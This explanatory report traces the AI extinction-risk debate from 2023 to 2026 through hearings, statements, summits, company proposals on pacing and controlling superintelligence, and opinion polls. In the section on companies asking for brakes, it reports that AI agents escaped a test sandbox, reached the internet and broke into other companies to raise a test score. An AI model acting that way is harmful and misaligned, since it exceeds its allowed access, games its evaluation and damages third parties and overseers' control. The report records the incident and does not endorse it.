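Some readers in his own circle defended this as the ordinary enforcement of a treaty. Others pointed out that he meant to enforce it against countries that had never signed. Most of the disagreement depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. If AI is almost certain to kill everyone, stopping it may be worth a considerable risk of war. The argument is much weaker if the chance is 5%, the median AI researcher's estimate that autumn, especially if milder measures could reduce the risk.

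The following day, a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's prediction at a White House briefing, and some people in the room laughed. Few governments have ever seriously considered his policy, but he had claimed bluntly in a mainstream magazine that AI could kill everyone, and the institute's letter looked moderate by comparison.

### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. The hearing took place largely because of the launch of ChatGPT. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of software imitating his voice to read a speech written by ChatGPT.

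Unemployment was such a familiar worry that a senator could mistake a warning about human extinction for one about jobs. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". But Altman was writing about extinction, in 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI.

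Altman did not correct him, but answered that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", that it would still automate some jobs entirely, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Marcus was less confident. He said that new technology had always created new work, but that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Still without mentioning extinction, Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

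The witnesses wanted different rules. Altman proposed requiring developers to get a licence and pass tests for any model above a certain level of ability. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that he also wanted a new agency, either American or global. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level department and an international research centre for AI safety. Montgomery opposed regulating the technology itself and asked for rules on particular uses, with the strictest for the riskiest. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

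After Altman testified, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress never passed a licensing law. His testimony mattered more for publicizing that the head of the best-known AI company thought AI might be dangerous.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) referred more directly to "existential risk" and said AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. It repeated the proposal for an international inspectorate and suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year.

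### One sentence

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the shortest of these documents, a one-sentence statement, on 30 May. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make this easier.

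The statement was news mainly because of who signed it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and professors from Chinese universities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

The statement was easy to sign because it was short and did not give the size of the risk, explain how extinction would happen or ask anyone to stop doing anything. Altman, who had not backed the pause, could endorse it without changing his company's plans. Its subject was also clearer than the March letter's, because it did not mention jobs, bias or propaganda. Critics thought the statement drew attention away from present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said societies could deal with several risks at once, but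 this did not satisfy them.

Politicians responded quickly. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and his office listed "existential threats" among the subjects discussed. After the statement came out, he wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully, and in early June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

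American officials were more restrained. In July the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies to test their systems before release. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and required officials to study AI's effects on workers. The order mentioned the danger of a model evading human control, but not extinction.

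### What governments would sign

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where Turing and Good had worked on wartime codes. The United States and China, which had rarely signed the same document on AI, both signed the resulting declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union.

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and they listed "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible causes. The declaration doesn't mention extinction, and a catastrophe could be much smaller. It mentions employment only in a list of fields where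 people already use AI.

The Bletchley Declaration imposes no duty on governments or companies. Its practical results were a British AI Safety Institute to test new models and an international report on the state of the science, which Bengio agreed to lead, as a minister told the UK Parliament. The countries also planned more summits, in South Korea and France, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023).

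Job losses dropped out of the debate surprisingly quickly. The March letter mentioned them, and senators brought them up repeatedly in May, but the May statement and the November declaration had a narrower focus. The statement's narrower focus was probably deliberate. At Bletchley, governments that disagreed on most other issues also had a practical reason to avoid arguing about labour markets, because each already had a ministry responsible for them.

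### Were the companies advertising?

The heads of three leading AI companies had signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction, yet they continued to develop it. Critics suggested two reasons they might have signed without believing the warning. One was advertising, since the warning implied that their products were very powerful. The other was regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for such rules, and Ng made a similar complaint.

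The suspicion of regulatory capture had some basis. Altman had asked for licences, which require lawyers, auditors and months of waiting that a large company can handle more easily than a small one. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high risk" category in the EU's planned AI Act.

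He had partly answered this at the Senate hearing, where he said that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023). *Governance of superintelligence* would likewise exempt smaller companies and open-source projects from licences and audits if their models fall below a high capability threshold.

That exemption protects start-ups with modest models, but a start-up about to catch up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI also wrote that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the strictest rules would have applied to future products and not to ChatGPT.

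The idea that the companies invented the danger is much less plausible. Good and Bostrom wrote about it long before there were AI products to sell, and Altman wrote his sentence about the continued existence of humanity before OpenAI was founded. Many signatories had no AI company to protect, and Hinton gave up a job at one. LeCun also had an interest, since his employer, Meta, gave its models away and a licensing system could have made that difficult.

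The companies' response to an actual bill is a better test of regulatory capture. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and made them liable in some cases. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, but Congress was not close to passing any.

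If OpenAI had wanted safety rules mainly to keep competitors out, it should have been more inclined to support a bill like this, although the bill's cost threshold would have exempted most small competitors anyway. Its opposition better supports a milder criticism, that it is easy to call for regulation before anyone has drafted it.

The advertising charge is harder to test, because sincere and insincere executives would say much the same things. Critics repeated it in January 2026, when Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Quartz called the essay partly a "positioning statement" for his company. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a personal newsletter, rejected the idea that Amodei was stoking fear to protect his market position, and thought he felt obliged to describe what he saw coming. Both judgments rest on what Amodei wrote. Actions that cost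 a company money would be better evidence of sincerity, but there were few before 2026.

### Governments change the subject

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises went further than Bletchley, although each company would set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promises.

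American policy changed when Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day, and three days later ordered officials to remove what he regarded as barriers to American leadership in AI. The organisers of the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, called it the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also promised that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them.

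About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement omits the warning of catastrophic harm made at Bletchley about fifteen months earlier, and includes an aim to shape "the future of work and labour markets" for the better. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security.

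Altman also changed his emphasis. On 8 May 2025, in his first testimony to Congress since the 2023 hearing, he told senators that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, Fortune (2025) reported. The hearing was about how to beat China. He argued against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful systems, although he had proposed something similar in 2023. He may have changed his mind about the effects of regulation, or he may have adjusted to a new audience. His company was also much larger than in 2023 and had more to lose from a delay.

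In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "doomerism", often expressed in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that it had then become fashionable to talk about opportunity. Despite this change, he thought people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He believed that AI better than humans at essentially everything might be two years away. Semafor reports that his list of dangers includes AI seizing power, governments using it for repression and individuals making biological weapons. He considered disaster plausible but not inevitable.

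The debate continued outside government. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

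The institute had learned from its 2023 request for a six-month pause, which could have run out with nothing settled. This time it made the ban depend on scientific and public agreement, though the statement does not specify who would decide that either had been reached. The introduction also lists both people's economic obsolescence and human extinction among its concerns. This broader appeal may help explain the unusual mix of signatories.

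### The companies ask for brakes

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies. They did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. The incident was a real case of AI systems pursuing a goal outside the limits people had set, which Bostrom's readers had mostly had to imagine until then, although nobody died and the agents were not trying to take over anything.

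A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) put their number at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

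Employees at leading AI companies wanted the government to prepare the means of slowing AI down in case this became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported, not quite accurately, that they wanted the government to slow it down. Zvi pointed out the difference in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, while wishing that the employees had gone further.

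The signatories had a good reason to address a government rather than their own employers. Suppose two companies would both prefer going slowly together to racing. If only one slows down, it loses customers and staff, and the other may build the dangerous system anyway, so each has a reason to keep going whatever it expects the other to do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual way out is an agreement that each side can check. The 2026 signatories were asking first for a way to verify a pause, which the Future of Life Institute had lacked when it called for a verifiable pause in 2023.

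Amodei took the idea further on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Competitors who rarely agreed now supported him in public. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

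Within two days of Amodei's essay, Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, writing that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. The employees had asked the American government for help, but it decided to let the companies police themselves.

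### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Altman called the original version a "bumbling preview" and said he looked forward to the next four years with more reservations than before, Free Press Journal (2026) reported. He linked to an essay in which OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". People might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what they want, if it was vastly beyond their understanding.

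OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes letting the limit on superintelligence rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. It says the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because this has become harder as models have improved. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position" for him, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

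The position was not entirely new for his company, though. In February 2023, OpenAI had raised the idea of limiting the growth of computing power, and that May it raised the idea of limiting yearly progress. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the more recent source was a 22 November essay by Pachocki calling for shared measures of progress.

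Any such limit requires a way to measure how capable an AI is. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Suppose a model gives the next word in a text a probability of 1/2 and the word after that a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4 (the square root of 1/16), and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

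Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it has improved fairly steadily as models have grown. But it depends on the text being predicted, so companies would have to agree on which text to use. It can also miss progress from reinforcement learning, which has made models much better at reasoning but isn't designed to improve their prediction of ordinary text. It is also unclear how a perplexity score would show how far AI had surpassed people, since language models were already better than people at guessing the next word before ChatGPT existed. Much of the measurement would have to come from the "other evaluations".

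The essay mentions neither extinction nor jobs. It is about people keeping control, which they could lose without anyone dying, and it describes continued progress as imperative. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". If so, that is the sort of sacrifice that was missing in 2023, although the company has not published the cost and had recent, serious security failures to repair. Suspicion about its motives is still reasonable. A company near the front could benefit from a limit that stopped others from overtaking it, but it would also be among the first to reach that limit.

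OpenAI has become less specific about enforcement. In 2023 it wanted an international authority that could inspect laboratories, demand audits and restrict what companies released. In 2026 it asks developers to agree on common standards, and says every leading lab should be willing to promise to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control. It does not propose an inspection body or say what should happen to a lab that refuses.

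## How did public opinion change?

Far more people were talking about AI within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, but the public took some months to become more worried about it. In the United States, 38% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in mid-December 2022, and 52% did by the following August. That share has hardly changed since, although AI has become much more capable.

Fear that AI might end the human race also became more common in America and Britain. It is hard to say how common, because pollsters in 2023 got figures ranging from 4% to 61% depending on what they asked.

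### Attention rose first

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki et al., 2023) counted how many people used the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence each week in a random sample of English-language tweets. The number was steady until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide.

The tone of the tweets showed no lasting change. A computer model rated each one as positive, neutral or negative, and the only topic whose tone shifted sharply was cryptocurrency. Some of the new attention was advertising, because cryptocurrency promoters had begun adding the AI hashtag to their posts, and "memecoins" and "binance" became two of the words most typical of tweets about AI. Twitter's users were also not a cross-section of the public, so these results are better evidence of attention to AI than of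 public opinion about it.

Newspapers reacted in much the same way. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) found 273 headlines about AI in ten newspapers from the United States and four European countries in the six months before the launch, and 1,409 in the six months after. The monthly number kept growing, from 44 in November to 446 in May, so the launch began the rise but cannot explain all of it. By May the newspapers also had GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation to write about.

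Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, but negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%. Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an "AI anxiety index" from nine features of a headline, such as whether AI is the subject of the sentence and whether the verb describes something only people do. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that this is because regional papers had less experience of covering AI. That is plausible, but some regional papers had published so few headlines about AI before the launch that their starting level is uncertain. The change in anxiety is therefore much less certain than the fivefold growth in coverage.

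### When did people become more concerned?

As with the surveys of AI researchers, only a repeated question can show that opinion has changed. The best series on AI in general comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

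| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of people with mixed feelings fell by ten percentage points, and the share who were excited fell by five.

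Pew changed its wording after the first survey, but this does not explain the jump in concern, which came between two later surveys with identical wording. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. The change could have affected the comparison between 2021 and 2022, but the level of concern was almost the same in both years.

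The flat results since 2023 could hide growing alarm among people who were already concerned, because Pew asks which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is. Someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The latest survey also ended more than three weeks before OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test.

Pew's results are fairly trustworthy because it uses a probability sample, meaning that it recruits people at random, mostly by writing to random addresses. It then weights the answers so that groups such as the young or the less educated count in proportion to their share of the population. Some people refuse to take part, so the sample is imperfect, but nobody can join just because the subject interests them or they want the reward.

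Anyone can sign up to an opt-in panel, which makes it cheaper and quicker to use. Pollsters weight these samples too, but weighting by age or education does not help if the young people who join differ from other young people, or if some of them click through the questions without reading. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its random panel and got 3%.

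Roser compared five recent American surveys, all based on probability samples, and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in each. The size of the difference depended on the question. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle option, only 9% of people gave the positive answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% chose good. Some of the people who seem undecided in Pew's results would probably give a positive answer if they had to choose.

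### Fear for human survival

Pew's question covers harms ranging from bad customer service to human extinction. Other pollsters have asked specifically about extinction, though less regularly.

In April 2015, 44% of Americans polled by Monmouth University were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In the last week of January 2023, 55% were, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Both samples were small enough that chance could account for a difference of roughly 8 points, but the 11-point rise is probably real.

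Other views had barely changed. In 2015, 42% of Americans expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 41% did in 2023. This pessimism was common decades before AI was widely available. When another pollster asked the same question in 1987, 39% expected more harm.

The polls do not show whether ChatGPT caused the 11-point rise. The second poll took place eight weeks after the launch, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it, but the first poll was nearly eight years earlier and the increase could have come at any time in between. People who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were also about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. If news about ChatGPT had caused most of the rise, the people who followed that news should have been more worried than the rest.

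British polls show more precisely when opinion changed. The polling company YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov (2023), 5% included robots or AI in 2016 and 7% did in February 2022. About fifteen months later, around the time of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, 17% did. AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose in that period, although many more people still chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

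The same survey suggests that Britons had changed their minds about what might cause extinction but had not become more afraid of it. About one in ten thought it likely in their lifetime, no more than the year before. The share who wanted the government to plan for threats from robots and AI rose 20 points in a year, to 64%.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies attitudes to machines that might have minds, surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023. Opposition to building such machines was higher in 2023, when 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. The surveys were too far apart to show whether opposition grew before or after ChatGPT's launch.

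### Why one poll found 61% and another 4%

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the project updated until January 2024, includes several 2023 polls on extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked whether AI's uncontrollable effects could put humankind's future at risk. Public First, a British research firm, presented seven dangers and asked which posed a real risk to civilisation. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to the effective altruism movement, asked about the likelihood of extinction over different periods and about its most likely cause. Along with an American poll by YouGov, they produced these results:

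| Pollster and month in 2023 | View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | AI could put humankind's future at risk | 61% |
| YouGov, April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Public First, March | Real risk that AI leads to a breakdown in civilisation | 28% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
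| Rethink Priorities, April | The same within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

The same person could think that AI could do terrible damage, feel somewhat concerned about it, consider extinction unlikely in the next ten years and still think nuclear war more dangerous. The 61% and the 4% therefore don't contradict each other, but reporting only one of them would be very misleading. People can also agree that something could happen with very little conviction. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, half of respondents to a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat.

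Questions that ask for a number are no more reliable. When Public First offered Americans six possible answers in March 2023, their median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction within a hundred years was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities reported a median of 15% for extinction by 2100. The difference is more likely to come from the form of the answer than from Americans becoming fifteen times more pessimistic in three months. The form of the answer was also the more likely explanation when AI researchers gave very different dates for nearly the same event.

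Not every change of wording matters this much. YouGov got the same result, 46%, in two polls that asked about extinction differently. The first asked about it just after a question that quoted the pause letter on AI's "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this would put people in a fearful mood, so a few days later YouGov asked a new sample about extinction first, let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it, and listed eight other possible causes.

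AI ranked fifth of the nine causes on the longer list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. The answers were also inconsistent, since 66% of people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, but only 43% had been concerned about it ending at all when YouGov asked without mentioning a cause. Naming a specific cause seems to make people more concerned about extinction, much as mentioning loss of control had raised AI researchers' estimates.

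YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel and selects people who resemble a random sample of the population. This is better than accepting every volunteer, but results for particular groups still need care. In April 2023, 60% of its respondents under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth, which used a random telephone sample, had found the reverse in January, with the oldest group most worried and the youngest least. It is more likely that at least one of the samples was misleading than that young people became much more frightened in ten weeks.

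### Opinion in late 2026

In September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The combined 73% is 18 points higher than Monmouth's result from January 2023. Both universities used random telephone samples, so the difference is not due to opt-in panels. It might be partly due to wording, since Monmouth asked whether people were "worried", while Quinnipiac asked whether they were "concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen, which is easier to agree with. Concern probably did rise, but it is uncertain by how much.

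When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, so the 73% do not necessarily expect machines to rebel. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a poll taken in the middle of that month, although most respondents were also worried about AI acting alone. Hinton and Bengio had warned about both dangers. The public seems to find human misuse easier to believe in, even after a summer in which AI agents broke into companies without anyone telling them to.

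Most Americans also thought AI was developing too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% held this view, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% wanted it to be faster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

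People agreed less on what to do about the speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that most people wanted AI slowed but very few wanted it stopped. Part of the difference is that Quinnipiac's question described a temporary stop and gave a good reason for it. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, leaving almost a third with no opinion.

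Polls from 2023 are too inconsistent to show that support for slowing AI has grown since then. In March 2023, Public First found that 33% of Americans wanted to slow AI development, while 39% wanted to keep the current pace and 11% wanted to speed up. Four months later the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, published a YouGov poll of voters in which 72% wanted to slow down. Events in those four months may explain some of the difference, but the wording may too, since an advocacy group can choose a question that suits it.

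Democrats and Republicans differ more on some questions about AI than on others. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, which is a small gap for American politics. But about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump opposed slowing AI down that month, which may have made his supporters reluctant to back a slowdown, even if they were uneasy about AI.

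### Other countries

Americans are unusually concerned about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, roughly half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece had similar levels of concern (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited.

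Brazil is a surprising member of that group. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises an eight-country study from 2021 in which people in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more excited about AI than people in richer countries. Brazilian opinion may have changed a lot between the two surveys, but the comparison is only suggestive because the pollsters asked different questions.

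Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, asking each to rate 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from raising living standards to seeing humans as a threat. People thought many of the scenarios likely, but often considered them risky and not very useful. Whether people liked a scenario was more strongly linked to how useful it seemed than to how risky it seemed, and how likely it seemed made no clear difference. Respondents would therefore tolerate some risk from an application they thought worth having, and were not simply afraid of AI. A single survey cannot show whether ChatGPT changed their views.

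The most recent comparison is a poll that Public First conducted for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026 in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian report on the results, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 45% to 51% of people in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted it to continue. Between 55% and 65% thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Europeans and Canadians were about as worried about this as Americans.

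According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of American respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The last two groups' answers could be consistent with the median of 1% that the same firm found in 2023, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is arguably a moderate or even significant risk. The 17% is harder to reconcile with that median. It may include people who wanted to express strong disapproval of AI, since few people who were nearly certain of extinction would go on living much as before.

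### How much of this did ChatGPT cause?

Americans did not become more concerned about AI immediately after ChatGPT's launch. Pew began a survey twelve days later, in December 2022, and found the same level of concern as a year earlier. That may have been too soon for opinion to change, but by the end of January most Americans had heard of ChatGPT or something like it, and Monmouth still found general pessimism about AI at its 2015 level. If the Pew and Monmouth questions measure roughly the same attitude, most of the rise in concern came between February and July 2023.

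GPT-4, the rival chatbots and the spring's public warnings all came in that period, and no pollster asked the same question often enough to separate their effects. Some smaller pieces of evidence help. AI Impacts' list includes two YouGov polls on whether programs that write text are good or bad for society. In January, 13% said they were good and 36% said they were bad. In May, the figures were 19% and 34%. Opinion of these programs improved slightly in the same months in which people probably became more concerned about AI as a whole, so using ChatGPT or seeing what it wrote seems unlikely to have been the main cause of their concern.

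The statement on extinction does not seem to have made much difference to everyday worry either. In April, 29% of people surveyed by Rethink Priorities worried at least a fair amount about AI's effects on their lives or on society. Just after the statement came out, 32% did. The pause letter itself may not have been very persuasive. When YouGov randomly varied its question about a six-month pause, 57% supported one when the letter wasn't mentioned and 61% did after reading about it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

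A gradual build-up of news explains the change in public opinion better than any single document does. Newspapers published ten times as many headlines about AI in May as they had in November, and many of the stories were about warnings from people who had built the technology. ChatGPT was an indirect cause, because editors would have had less reason to put the warnings on the front page if their readers had never heard of a chatbot. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have created the same audience a few months later, just as it might have changed researchers' forecasts.

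The incidents of 2026 have had little effect on general opinion so far. In March, before the break-ins, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September it found that 53% did. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a rise that small could be due to chance in a sample of 1,277.

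Fear of the worst outcomes may have grown faster. YouGov described concern as rising quickly in America, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described the same trend in Britain. But the September polls came just after Amodei called for a slowdown and a researcher who had left Anthropic gave a public warning, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about companies wanting a slowdown. Any increase that month may be due as much to those warnings as to what the agents did in July.

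## How does the fear of losing work compare with the fear of extinction?

About twice as many Americans see a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65%) as see a high risk of it causing human extinction (33%), according to an October 2026 poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. The fear for jobs is also much older, but after ChatGPT's launch it spread to people who had felt safe, especially graduates who write, program or do other desk work.

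Most of those jobs still exist. Economists have found weaker employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

### Writers and programmers instead of drivers

ChatGPT could write a passable essay or a short computer program, but it could not drive a truck. In March 2023, less than four months after the launch, two widely quoted estimates reversed much of Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs by risk of automation. That ranking had put drivers and factory workers among those most at risk, along with office support workers, who stayed near the top in the new estimates.

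The first was *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this test to official descriptions of the tasks in each American occupation. About 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. Mathematicians, tax preparers and writers were among the most exposed, while short-order cooks and dishwashers were hardly exposed.

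These figures depend on software that mostly did not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster with a language model alone. The share rose to between 47% and 56% with programs built around the model.

Later that month, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. They had added up fractions of jobs, and they expected AI to help most of the affected workers rather than replace them. In the United States, they assumed it would replace about 7% of workers. Many headlines nevertheless presented the estimate as a forecast that 300 million people would lose their jobs.

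Exposure to AI differs from job loss. Suppose a law firm's paralegals each work 40 hours a week and spend half that time on tasks that AI can do twice as fast. The same work now takes 30 hours, so the firm could dismiss a quarter of its paralegals. But it could also charge less, and if lower prices bring in a third more work, it would still need all of them. Neither an exposure estimate nor Frey and Osborne's 47% shows which of these will happen.

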